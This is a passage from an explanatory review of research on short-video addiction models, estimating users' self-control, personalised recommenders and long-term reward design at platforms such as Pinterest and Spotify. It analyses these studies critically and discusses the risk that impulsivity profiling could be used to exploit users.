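Here C is current consumption and δ is the share of the stock that fades in each period. The person chooses consumption to maximise total enjoyment over time, taking into account how consuming today affects the future. The stock behaves much like satiation in the model of Leqi and colleagues, except that it can make further consumption more attractive.

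Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fit part of this theory to records of short-video watching. For each video they fit the equation:

preference score = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the seconds watched, and T is the stock of earlier watching in the same session. The parameter a is the benefit of starting to watch, b is how fast that benefit declines, and w is how much earlier watching adds to it. If w is positive, users gain more from continuing when they have already watched more. Xu and colleagues call such users addicted.

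One dataset, described in *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers 10,000 volunteers who watched 153,561 videos. The volunteers installed software that recorded their viewing, and Shang, Li and colleagues analysed the first week. The other dataset, KuaiRec, covers 1,411 users of Kuaishou, almost all of whom saw the same 3,327 videos. The average w was positive in both. Xu and colleagues estimate that the addictive phase of a session, in which watching becomes more rewarding, lasts 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 minutes in the second before fatigue sets in. They found almost no such pattern on a shopping site.

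Fitting a, b and w separately for each user gave a w close to zero for people who had watched fewer than 100 videos. Those with 100 to 200 had the highest w but a short addictive phase, and those with more than 300 had a moderate w and a longer phase. The first dataset contains only about 100 views per person, so many individual estimates must be very uncertain.

These estimates don't use the rational part of the theory. The equation describes the benefit of one video at a time, and the fitting doesn't test whether viewers foresee the consequences of watching. Other evidence suggests that many don't. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) quotes a study of an American short-drama platform by the economist Renjie Bao. He inferred viewers' plans from how they bought credit, and estimated that paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended.

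### Does the fit show addiction?

The most serious problem is the preference score. Xu and colleagues calculate it as the predicted probability of a click plus the completion rate, which is the time watched divided by the length of the video. Watch time is therefore on both sides of the equation, and the two sides will be related even if nobody is addicted. An invented viewer who never tires and never forms a habit shows how:

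| Video | Time watched | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second clip, skipped | 3 seconds | 0.1 |
| 30-second clip, finished | 30 seconds | 1.0 |
| 10-minute video, half watched | 300 seconds | 0.5 |

Here, the completion rate rises and then falls as watch time increases, but only because nobody can watch a short clip for long and people often leave long videos unfinished. Xu and colleagues would interpret this pattern as addiction followed by fatigue.

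A positive w can also arise when watching one video has no effect on whether the user finishes the next. Someone may finish most videos on a free evening but skip most of them while waiting for a bus. Earlier watching and current completion are both high on the free evening, and this can make w positive.

The stock hardly accumulates, either. Xu and colleagues set the fading rate at 0.9 per video, so only a tenth of the stock remains after each one. If every video adds 1.5, the stock goes from 1.5 to 1.65 and levels off at about 1.67, so an hour of watching leaves almost the same stock as three videos. Their printed formula for T also gives the most weight to the first videos of the session, although under the theory the latest videos should count most.

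The figure of 6.7 minutes is doubtful too. It comes from the ratio a/b, the value of C at which the score peaks when there is no stock. But C measures the time spent on one video, and most videos in the larger dataset last less than a minute. Xu and colleagues note that their estimates are close to the 5.63 minutes that students at the Arab Open University watched per view, but those students were watching lectures, according to the title of the cited study.

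The demographic results need a different reading from the one Xu and colleagues give. They report these figures as the proportion of addicted users in each group:

| Group | Figure |
|---|---|
| Men | 49.3% |
| Women | 50.7% |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 35.9% |
| Aged 36 to 55 | 34.1% |
| Over 55 | 30.0% |

The figures for gender and the figures for age each add up to 100%, so they look like shares of the addicted users, with women making up 50.7%. They can't be rates of addiction, because the overall rate would then have to be about 50% according to the gender figures but between 30% and 36% according to the age figures.

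Xu and colleagues describe the gender difference as minor, but Shang and colleagues report that only 42.9% of the volunteers were women. If the figures are shares of the users with a positive w, and the analysis kept that gender balance, women were about 37% more likely than men to have a positive w. The age figures can't support the claim that young people are more susceptible unless we know how many volunteers were young.

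A platform could run two better tests with the same kind of data. It could replace the completion rate with a measure that doesn't involve watch time, such as whether people later say they were glad they watched. It could also shuffle the order of the videos within each session and refit the equation. Shuffling removes any build-up from one video to the next but leaves the viewer's mood and free time as they were. If w stays just as high, it doesn't measure addiction.

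### Simulated viewers and a more varied feed

Xu and colleagues use the fitted equation to train AddictSim, a language model that predicts how long a given person will watch a given video. During training, the model proposes several watch times and becomes more likely to repeat those that the equation scores above the batch average. Training starts with the average values of a, b and w, which helps because the individual values are noisy, and then switches to each user's own.

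AddictSim predicted session totals more accurately than the other training methods Xu and colleagues tried, with an average error of 2.03 compared with 2.28 for the next best. For single videos, the errors were 0.63 and 0.65. The model predicts C on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.63 means the prediction is off by a factor of about four. For a video watched for 30 seconds, that is like predicting either 6 seconds or more than 2 minutes. Errors were also larger for rural users, whom Xu and colleagues consider more prone to addiction.

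Xu and colleagues then tested whether a more varied feed would help. They reordered the videos from each session with two algorithms, CP-Fair and P-MMF, which gave less popular categories more exposure. AddictSim predicted how long people would watch each video in the new order. When they fitted the addiction equation to these predictions, the peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and w went from positive to negative.

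The simulated viewers may have watched less because the recommended videos interested them less. The algorithms move less popular videos up the list, and people would probably watch those for less time whether or not variety weakens a habit. The simulation doesn't measure what viewers gained or what they would have done instead. The predictions also come from a model trained on the addiction equation, so the equation's faults carry over to the result.

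Xu and colleagues report that similar videos keep people watching for longer, but they also conclude that similarity is a main cause of fatigue. Both could be true at different points in a session, but the simulation doesn't separate them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a platform could use AddictSim to schedule content so that adults keep coming back without burning out. A model of compulsive use can therefore help a platform encourage it.

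Evidence from real viewers is mixed. In *Can't Stop Scrolling*, Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues used a standard psychological questionnaire to identify addicted users, who tended to watch a narrower range of content than others. But narrow viewing could just as easily be a result of compulsive use as a cause. Shang and colleagues tracked how many categories people watched over a week and found that this number stayed steady for active users and fell for inactive ones. The two findings are compatible because heavy use is not the same as addiction. A randomised trial that varied the feed and then asked people how much control they had over their viewing would be much more informative than either study.

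### What "addicted" means in each model

Clinicians define a behavioural addiction by its consequences. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as continuing a behaviour despite harm and with diminished control. Both major diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, recognise gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. The ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, but the DSM-5-TR lists it only as a condition for further study. Neither manual recognises social media addiction. The word "addiction" refers to quite different things in the studies in this section that use it.

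| Source | Who counts as addicted | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Livella and colleagues | Simulated users who choose short-term rewards too often over 200 steps | Anything about real people |
| Xu and colleagues | Viewers with a positive w | Harm, and whether the person wants to stop |
| Wang and colleagues | People whose questionnaire answers suggest addiction | A clinician's assessment |

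Livella and colleagues state that their categories are not clinical diagnoses. Lindström and colleagues similarly note that their data show that people respond to likes, but do not show whether heavy use is addictive. Someone who posts more after getting more likes may simply enjoy being liked.

Questionnaires are closer to the clinical idea because they cover harm and control. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, for example, covers preoccupation, using social media to change one's mood, needing more of it, withdrawal, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse. But its designers adapted these criteria from substance addiction, so a high score doesn't show that social media use involves the same mental process.

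Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, looked for that process directly. They recruited 122 people who described themselves as addicted to TikTok and 113 who did not, and offered them time on TikTok in return for effort. In one condition, the videos were grey and silent. According to theories of addiction, addicts will want the reward more than others do and will keep working for it even when it becomes less pleasant. The researchers found neither pattern in the self-described addicts, although participants liked the grey, silent version much less. The evidence that the two groups wanted TikTok equally was weak, and one online session may not capture how people use it late at night. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person who feels addicted has a high habit score and a low β.

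A designer can therefore use these models to compare policies, but not to label individuals. Two people might have the same w and both watch for three hours a night, one while recovering from an operation and the other while losing sleep before work. To tell them apart, the platform would have to find out whether they have tried to cut down and failed, for instance by asking them or by offering viewing limits and checking who sets one and then repeatedly removes it.

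## Estimate how users differ and adapt recommendations to them

A user who watches clips every evening may love them or struggle to resist them. To adapt to this user, a platform needs to know which, but it can't tell from viewing records alone.

The choice score of Anwar and colleagues shows why. In the earlier example, a user whose weight on lasting value, λ, is 0.3 scores the documentary at 3.8 and the clip at 7.2, despite gaining more from the documentary. A second user with perfect self-control (λ = 1) who gains 3.8 from the documentary and 7.2 from the clip would give both items the same scores as the first. We could construct such a counterpart for any user and any catalogue, and the two would make the same choice from every slate, so no amount of viewing data would tell them apart. But replacing clips with documentaries could help the first user and would harm the second.

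### Working back from behaviour to what people want

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that this difficulty arises almost everywhere that algorithms learn from human behaviour. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but observes only actions. They compare the task to sonar. A submarine crew can convert the time a sound takes to return into a distance because physicists know how fast sound travels in water. A recommender needs a similar theory of how preferences produce clicks, and collecting more clicks does not remove that need.

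Their example is a pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so has bought only small bags. The pantry records that Doritos disappear quickly and orders larger bags, so the owner's precaution stops working.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. For example, clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end. If a type of content gets many clicks but few people finish it, clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want from it. The paper describes an audit of Facebook that found such a gap. The News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, although users said they valued both equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no such pattern.

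Giving more weight to less automatic behaviours helps, but even those are not fully deliberate. To estimate what people would choose if they thought carefully, the designer has to assume how the gap changes for behaviour more deliberate than any in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues also count commenting as more deliberate, but it may be a poor guide because people can write angry replies without much reflection.

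### Data that separate taste from self-control

Choices made in advance are more informative than immediate clicks. In the earlier example, both users click on a clip worth 4 units, although the impatient user (k = 1) would gain 10 from the documentary and the patient user (k = 0.1) only 3. If the platform asks them to choose what to watch ten days from now, the impatient user prefers the documentary, with a discounted value of 0.63 against 0.36 for the clip, while the patient user still prefers the clip, by 2.0 to 1.2.

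The platform should randomly assign users to choose for tonight or for later. Otherwise, the people choosing for later would be those who plan their viewing without being asked, who may differ from other users and may plan at calmer times of day.

Each kind of extra data has its own weaknesses.

| Extra data | Sign of weak self-control | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The user often picks items they later call a waste of time | The items looked better than they were |
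| Choices for later | The user saves documentaries and plays clips | The user saves what they feel they ought to like |
| Delays assigned at random | The user prefers clips less as the delay grows | The user can't predict their mood that far ahead |
| Limits the user chooses | The user sets a limit and then keeps overriding it | The user's circumstances have changed |

These signs are also hard to detect in one person. In Milkman and colleagues' study of film rentals, the rates of reversal they compared differed by only 2 percentage points. One customer would have to provide about 2,200 pairs of films of each kind for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error. The study could detect it only by pooling data from thousands of customers.

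Surveys have a similar limit, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a platform doesn't need to survey everyone. If a sample shows that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, whoever stocks the pantry can apply this to similar people. This gives the platform a reasonable starting guess for each person, though it will be wrong for some, such as 50-year-olds who eat Doritos happily.

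### Can a platform measure patience directly?

Psychologists usually measure k with a questionnaire about money. Ding, Bickel and Pan (2017), in *$1 Today or $2 Tomorrow?*, used answers from a Facebook app that offered its users psychological tests. People chose between $1,000 after a delay of between a week and five years and a series of smaller amounts immediately. There was also a version with $100 after a month. The amount V at which someone switches from waiting to taking the money gives:

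k = (A − V)/(V × D)

Here A is the delayed amount and D is the delay. Suppose someone would take $950 now over $1,000 in 30 days, but would wait rather than take $900. Their k is between about 0.0018 and 0.0037 per day, so these choices narrow k only to within a factor of about two. Averaging over several delays, as Ding and colleagues did, reduces the error.

A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Low reliability makes the measure's correlations with other variables look weaker than they are. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 with another trait would appear as about 0.25. Even a perfectly reliable score would not measure self-control alone, because earlier studies cited by Ding and colleagues link discounting to age, income, personality, intelligence and culture.

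Few users would fill in such a questionnaire, so Ding and colleagues tried to infer k from Facebook Likes. They had both Likes and answers for 6,330 people. Liking the rapper Lil Wayne was most strongly associated with steep discounting, with a correlation of 0.077, which explains about 0.6% of the variation. Liking the webcomic *xkcd* was associated with patience, with a correlation of −0.052 with steep discounting. Likes for music and television were mostly more informative than Likes for drinking, smoking or "weed".

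Groups of related Likes did slightly better. Of 500 groups, 130 had a statistically significant correlation with discounting, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The most strongly correlated group, which included WikiLeaks and BBC Earth, had a correlation of −0.106 and explained about 1% of the variation in discounting.

Ding and colleagues then trained models to predict k from all of a person's Likes, using 3,508 people with at least 50 Likes each. They judged accuracy by the correlation between predicted and measured discounting. Condensing the Likes first into a shorter list of numbers, learned from millions of other users, more than doubled this correlation for four of the eight methods they tried. But even a doubled correlation can be too low to predict an individual's discounting well. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would reduce the typical error by only 5% compared with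 guessing the average for everyone. Ding and colleagues say they were seeking insight into behaviour, not a perfect predictor.

The study also leaves open whether patience with money predicts what people choose to watch. Liking a page involves no choice between now and later. The questionnaire covers delays of a week or more, while choices in a feed are about the next thirty seconds. Someone short of money may have good reason to take $900 today yet have no trouble closing an app. A platform could test the link by giving the questionnaire to a few thousand volunteers and checking whether steeper discounters have a wider gap between what they save and what they play. Without such evidence, a k measured with money is a weak reason to change anyone's feed.

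### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

Whichever measure a platform uses, its estimates for individuals will be noisy, and the most extreme ones will tend to be the most exaggerated. The standard remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards the population mean by an amount that depends on how noisy it is:

adjusted estimate = m + (x − m) × t²/(t² + e²)

Here m is the population mean, x is the person's raw estimate, t is the standard deviation of the true values across people, and e is the standard error of x. The fraction t²/(t² + e²) is the reliability of x.

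Suppose λ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across users, and the platform estimates one user's λ at 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2. The reliability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so the adjusted estimate is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the user's estimate stays at 0.2 as more data reduce its standard error, the adjusted estimate moves closer to 0.2.

| Amount of data | Standard error | Reliability | Adjusted estimate |
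|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 4 times as much | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 16 times as much | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 100 times as much | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

Shrinking the estimate can change the recommendation. Suppose this user will watch the documentary, and gain 8, only if their λ is above about 0.43. Otherwise they will do something else and gain 4. They would watch a drama worth 6 whatever their λ. Using the raw estimate of 0.2, the platform would recommend the drama. After shrinkage, the chance that λ is above 0.43 is about 55%, so recommending the documentary yields an average gain of 6.2, slightly more than the drama's 6.

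*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a working system with the same feature. In HeartSteps, a trial of an app that encourages people with high blood pressure to walk more, the algorithm learned about each user separately. It started with the same estimates for everyone, taken from a pilot study, and adjusted them as each user's own data came in.

Shrinkage works best when people cluster around the mean. The people Allcott and colleagues surveyed were more divided, between those content with their phone use and those who wanted to cut it a lot, so shrinking every estimate towards the overall mean would misjudge many in both groups. Shrinking towards the mean of similar users or, for discount rates, using log k helps. Shrinkage also delays help for the people who need it most, because the platform will treat someone whose true λ is 0.2 as nearly average until it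 has a lot of data. Such a person would get help sooner by asking for it in the settings.

### Policies that differ between users

Several systems already vary their recommendations by type of user, but most of them respond to differences other than self-control.

*UOEP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts recommendations to how active users are. In their simulations, users with low click rates did better when the recommender experimented more. The system trains five policies together. One maximises the average total reward, and the others maximise the average over only the worst 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of outcomes. If the possible outcomes were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the five policies would maximise averages of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. When a user arrives, each policy proposes a slate, and the system shows the slate with the highest expected reward.

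In simulators built from three datasets, total reward per session was 1.6%, 3.9% and 8.3% higher than with the best alternative. The worst-served users gained most. On data from Kuaishou, the lowest 30% of session rewards averaged 2.48, compared with 1.72 for a system trained only to predict clicks. The top 40% reached the maximum of 20 with both systems.

The system never assigns anyone to a group, and the bad outcomes it trains on include unlucky sessions by active users. Low activity is also a poor measure of self-control. Some people rarely use an app because it bores them, and others because they are holding back. Because the reward comes from clicks, the system would be trained to increase clicks from both kinds of users.

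Li and Tuzhilin (2024), in *Deep Pareto Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, adapt the trade-off between objectives to each user and situation. On Alibaba's video platform, watching more videos per session tends to go with spending less time there, but the correlation is below −0.7 for 29% of users and above −0.5 for 47%. Their system, DeepPRL, predicts how each video will do on each objective. A reinforcement learner then chooses the weights on those predictions, which may differ for the same person between a weekday morning and a weekend afternoon.

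In a live test on the platform, DeepPRL raised the click-through rate by 2%, videos viewed by 5% and viewing time by 7% compared with the existing system. Improving all three at once is impressive because they usually conflict. However, all three measure engagement, and showing more tempting items to people who struggle to stop could also raise them. Kleinberg and colleagues argue more generally in *The Inversion Problem* that balancing several objectives doesn't help if the data don't measure what people really want.

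*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a newer system at Pinterest that also personalises the trade-off. Operators can shift the overall balance between objectives with a single parameter while the system is running. If Pinterest had a measure of lasting value, this would make it easier to give that measure more weight.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Modeling User Novelty-Seeking Intent in Recommender Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to modelling a psychological trait. It treats a person's desire for novelty as the sum of a stable part and a part that changes from session to session. One level of the system sets a direction at the start of each session, and another picks items in line with it. The reward combines ratings with bonuses for novelty and variety.

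In their simulation, this system earned an average reward of 0.5080, compared with 0.5062 without the session level and 0.5012 for the best existing method. On data from Youku, Yelp and MovieLens, it beat the best alternative by 1.9% to 2.6%. But Li and colleagues had to fill in missing ratings with a formula that includes novelty seeking, so these tests are partly circular.

Wanting something new is different from being unable to resist something tempting, but the two-level structure would also suit self-control, which probably varies between a person's sessions too. A designer could replace novelty with immediate appeal, but would still need users' ratings, or the choices they make for later, to distinguish a lapse from a preference.

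| System | What varies between users | Does it model short-term reward seeking? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Which of five policies supplies the slate | No, it targets low activity |
| Li and Tuzhilin | Weights on kinds of engagement | No |
| Li and colleagues | Appetite for novelty | No, but it models a related trait |
| Xu and colleagues | How much earlier watching adds to the pull of the next video | Partly, though the measure is doubtful |
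| Anwar and colleagues | The weight λ on lasting value | Yes, but only in simulations |

The systems with the best evidence from live use therefore say least about self-control.

### Has the system really personalised?

A system that treats users differently may only be responding to noise. Ghosh and colleagues developed a test for this and applied it to HeartSteps, an app that decided five times a day whether to send a suggestion to be active. Its algorithm based each decision on a forecast of how much the suggestion would increase the user's step count over the next half hour. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, at least 90% of the forecasts agreed on whether a suggestion would help. This consistency could mean that the algorithm had learned what worked for those people, but it could also arise by chance, because each forecast reuses the earlier data and a few lucky responses at the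 start can influence the forecasts for weeks.

The test estimates how often such patterns would arise by chance:

1. Fit a model of each user's step counts to their data.
2. Set the effect of suggestions in the model to zero, and leave the user's circumstances and the unexplained variation as they were.
3. Run the algorithm again on these simulated users, 500 times.
4. Compare the number of users who seem to show a consistent pattern with the number in the real trial.

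The count was more extreme than 18 in about 20% of the re-runs, so the total could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the direction of the forecasts, because 17 of the 18 users in the real trial seemed to benefit from suggestions, more than in any re-run. When Ghosh and colleagues compared each of the 18 users with re-runs for that same person, 13 had patterns that chance was unlikely to produce.

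They also tested whether the algorithm had learned to use particular information. For 39 of 60 users, its forecasts depended consistently on how variable the person's recent activity had been, again more users than in any re-run. The forecasts depended consistently on app use for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than in the re-runs. The team had expected app use to be helpful, so this result gave them a reason to reconsider how they measured it.

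A platform could test estimates of self-control in the same way by simulating its users with the same λ for everyone, running its estimator on the simulated data, and measuring how much the estimates vary. If the estimates for its real users vary no more than that, the platform has found no differences to adapt to.

To find out whether personalisation is worthwhile, a platform has to run a randomised trial comparing it with the best single policy for everyone. Passing the test would not be enough to show this, because always sending suggestions might have worked equally well for the 17 HeartSteps users who seemed to benefit from them.

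### Protecting impulsive users or exploiting them

An accurate estimate of impulsivity would be valuable to anyone selling something tempting. Ding and colleagues cite studies that link steep discounting to drug abuse, pathological gambling and credit card default. *Social Media-based Substance Use Prediction* (2017) lists impulsivity as a risk factor for addiction and mentions earlier work that predicted substance use disorders from Likes. A list of impulsive users could therefore reveal something about their health, and a gambling company might pay for it.

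A system that maximises clicks can exploit weak self-control without estimating how impulsive each user is. Having that estimate also lets it predict how a person will respond to things they have never seen. For example, a platform can offer more clips to someone who watches them, but if it has also labelled that person impulsive, it can show them advertisements for expensive loans.

The label "impulsive" may also be a proxy for other characteristics. Half of the ten Likes most associated with steep discounting were for hip-hop or its performers, and one of the most strongly associated groups of Likes included jokes about school. Ding and colleagues note that Likes also carry information about ethnicity. A policy that steered "impulsive" users away from entertainment might therefore steer away teenagers and hip-hop fans, many of whom have no trouble with self-control.

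The people in the Facebook dataset had agreed to let researchers reuse their data. But once a model can infer discounting from Likes, a company can apply it to people who never took the test and don't know it exists. Agreeing to personalised recommendations doesn't cover this inference, so a platform should ask for consent separately, explain what it wants to infer, and let people refuse without losing the rest of the service.

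Discounting varies with age, so shrinking a 13-year-old's estimate towards an adult mean would bias it. A better estimate would require more sensitive data about someone too young to judge the consequences of sharing it. A parent can consent for the child, but that doesn't stop the platform from misusing the estimate. Turning off autoplay and setting a default time limit for all minors would be safer and would require no individual profiles. Some teenagers would lose features they could have used sensibly, but that seems less harmful than profiling all of them for impulsivity.

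For adults who consent, the platform should use the estimate only to choose recommendations, not for advertising or pricing, and should delete it on request. It should also check whether the people it labels impulsive have longer sessions than similar users whose recommendations ignore the estimate, and whether they say they regret the extra time. If both are true, the platform is exploiting them, even if it intended to protect them.

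## Choose a long-term reward and learn from delayed results

The designer needs a reward that rises when recommendations serve people well over weeks or months. If the reward is watch time instead, a policy that adapts to each user will learn how best to lengthen that user's sessions, even if the designer knows which users struggle with temptation. The system also has to learn from the long-term reward even though most of the results arrive late.

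### Five candidates

| Reward | Delay | Sparsity | How a system could raise it without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Weeks | One yes or no per user per period | Build habits that people would rather not have |
| Time to return | Hours or days | One number per visit | Give people reasons to keep checking back |
| Survey answers | Minutes to weeks | Few people answer | Find items whose predicted ratings are too high |
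| Learned preferences over long stretches of use | Weeks to collect, then immediate | Few judgments, but a predicted reward at every step | Exploit the errors of the judge or of the model |
| Early signals of later outcomes | Seconds to hours | Plentiful | Raise the signal but not the outcome |

Retention is the most direct of these rewards and the hardest to learn from. A user may see thousands of items in a month, but retention is recorded only once, as a yes or no at the end. The effects are also small. One of Pinterest's rewards improved retention by about 0.1%, which would raise the share of users active in a given week from 50% to 50.05%. A simple comparison would need around 8 million users in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error.

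Time to return, which Cai and colleagues use at Kuaishou, can be measured sooner and distinguishes a user who comes back tonight from one who comes back on Friday. But a platform could shorten it by splitting one story across ten clips.

Surveys are the only candidate reward that comes from asking users directly about value. Few people answer them, as Chen and colleagues found at MovieLens, so a platform would have to predict most people's answers. The wording also matters, because in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the articles people enjoyed most were not the ones that left them feeling better off.

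Early signals are plentiful, but they can stop predicting long-term value once a system optimises them. For example, saving an item may be correlated with returning next week only because keen users do both. In that case, persuading other people to save more would not make them more likely to return. Drug trials face the same problem, since a drug that lowers blood pressure does not necessarily prevent heart attacks.

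### Learning the reward from comparisons

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, avoid writing a formula for the reward by hand. A "teacher" looks at two stretches of user behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward for each step, so that the totals R_A and R_B predict the teacher's choices:

P(teacher prefers B) = e^(R_B) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If the totals are 2 for A and 3 for B, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers B is 73%. Training adjusts the step rewards until these predictions fit the teacher's judgments. The recommender then gets a reward at every request, even though the teacher compared only stretches of 100 requests.

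The teacher in the experiments was a short program that rated each session from 0 to 5 by comparing its length, or the gap between visits, with that user's average. Given two stretches of sessions, it preferred the one with the higher total. Using 20,000 comparisons from a short-video platform, PrefRec scored 21% higher than the best of seven other methods on session length and 55% higher on visit frequency. Xue and colleagues calculated these scores from logged sessions, without a live test, using the same 0-to-5 ratings as the teacher. The results therefore show that the method can learn a known preference from comparisons, but they don't show whether that preference is a good one.

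The preference is doubtful. Xue and colleagues assume that a user who visits increasingly often and consumes more each time is satisfied, but the same record could belong to someone who is losing control of their use. Users would be a better source of preferences. A platform could show people a summary of two of their own recent weeks and ask which they would rather repeat. It would collect these answers slowly, and people might misremember their weeks, but the rest of the method would work unchanged.

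### How Pinterest screened its early signals

Pinterest is an app for browsing and saving images, called Pins. Tapping a Pin opens a "closeup" with related Pins below it, so a user can go from Pin to Pin for a long time. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest's team looked for behaviour that predicts whether people keep coming back.

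The team began with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and recorded what they did on one further day, the "pivot day". About 4% of such people become active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team wanted to know what this 4% do differently from the rest on the pivot day.

It started with 174 measures of behaviour and combined them into about a thousand. A useful signal had to predict later visits, be visible during the session or soon after, and still predict visits once the model took related signals into account. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to shortlist signals for live tests but far too inaccurate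 to predict what one person will do.

The screening covers only people who rarely used Pinterest. It can help identify what turns occasional visitors into regular ones, but it can't show whether daily visitors would be better off visiting more.

### Why shallow browsing changed sign

The team measured each behaviour in two ways. They compared the amount on the pivot day with the user's past amounts, and they compared that day's amount per Pin seen with the user's typical rate over the previous two weeks. The table shows whether more of each behaviour went with more (+) or less (−) later activity.

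| Behaviour on the pivot day | By amount | By rate per Pin seen |
|---|---|---|
| Light engagement with many categories | + | − |
| Clicks on Pins | + | − |
| Use of many parts of the app | + | − |
| Deep engagement with many categories | + | + |
| Exploring from Pin to Pin | + | + |
| Saves | + | + |

Suppose someone usually sees 50 Pins, clicks on 5 and saves 1. On the pivot day they see 200, click on 12 and save 8. Clicks have more than doubled, but the click rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, while the save rate has doubled from 2% to 4%. The person clicked more mostly because they saw more Pins, but the higher save rate suggests that they found a larger share of them worth keeping.

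The Pinterest team concludes that shallow, high-volume browsing is a misleading signal. That seems right, but the minus signs don't show that clicking makes people less likely to return. If seeing many Pins itself predicts more visits, any behaviour that grows more slowly than the number of Pins seen will have a low rate on the days before those visits, and will get a minus sign even if it does no harm. Comparing days on which people saw equally many Pins would settle the question. The plus signs for saves and Pin-to-Pin exploration are more convincing, because dividing by the number of Pins seen tends to push them towards minus.

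### Pinterest's three rewards

The Pinterest team turned these findings into three kinds of reward.

1. *Deeper sessions.* Each recommendation earns credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session. An action i steps later counts γ^(i−1) times its full value. Opening more Pins earns nothing by itself.
2. *Abandoned closeups.* The system loses points when a user opens a Pin, leaves it almost immediately and does nothing useful afterwards.
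3. *New uses.* The system earns a point when a user engages with something unlike all their established interests, such as a keen cook who starts looking at garden designs.

For the first two, the ranking model predicts the reward for each Pin and adds the prediction to its usual weighted sum. The team chose the weights to keep immediate engagement about level. For the third, the team doubled the weight of the relevant examples in training. Tests on the home feed ran for three to four weeks, each on 1.5% of traffic.

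| Reward | Successful sessions | Time spent | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions (downloads and screenshots) | +0.36% | +0.10% | Downloads +0.7% |
| Abandoned closeups | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
| New uses | +0.10% | +0.15% | Weekly users with two or more uses +0.18% |

Rewarding later saves also raised successful sessions by 0.16%, and weekly active users rose by 0.1% in the tests of deeper sessions. When the team extended this reward to notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11%. These gains are small but consistent. However, a session counts as "successful" even if the user only runs a search or opens one Pin, and the tests didn't measure whether users thought the extra time was worth it.

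The team initially applied the penalty for abandoned closeups to any closeup shorter than one second. Overall results improved, but over a longer period, less active users engaged less and came back less often. For the most active users, the chance of a useful action rises sharply once a closeup lasts about a second. For the others, it rises at about half a second, so the rule was probably treating some of their ordinary browsing as failure. With a half-second threshold for less active users, the trends were positive in both groups.

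### Lasting listening habits at Spotify

Pinterest rewards what happens in a session and hopes that retention will follow. Spotify has instead tried to predict an outcome two months away. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender that they first wrote about in 2023. They compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of app use to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. Their solution is to forecast only whether the listener will form a habit with the recommended show:

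score = P(listens if recommended) × (1 + expected return days)

Return days are the days on which a person comes back to a show during the 59 days after first listening to it. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a comedy show and would then return on one day, and a 6% chance of trying a news show and would then return on five days. Counting the first day as well, the comedy show scores 0.20 (10% of two days) and the news show scores 0.36 (6% of six days). A recommender trained on immediate listening would choose the comedy show because the listener is more likely to try it.

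Separating the two factors lets the forecast of return days use data from everyone who discovered the show anywhere in the app, including through search. In experiments on past data, this approach needed up to 120,000 times less data than a general-purpose method. It assumes that people who find a show through a recommendation stick with it as much as people who searched for it. In a live test, the forecasts almost perfectly matched what listeners later did.

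That test gave each user one recommendation on the home screen. Among users for whom the policies did not all pick the same show, the new policy raised listening to the recommended show over 60 days by 81%, even though fewer people tried the show. In a larger test, Maystre and colleagues changed the ranking of a single shelf of shows for nine weeks. By the eighth week, users spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts overall. The 1.7% is a better measure of how much listening changed, because time spent on a new show may replace time spent on an old one. The effect took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have underestimated it.

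### Updating a 60-day forecast after ten days

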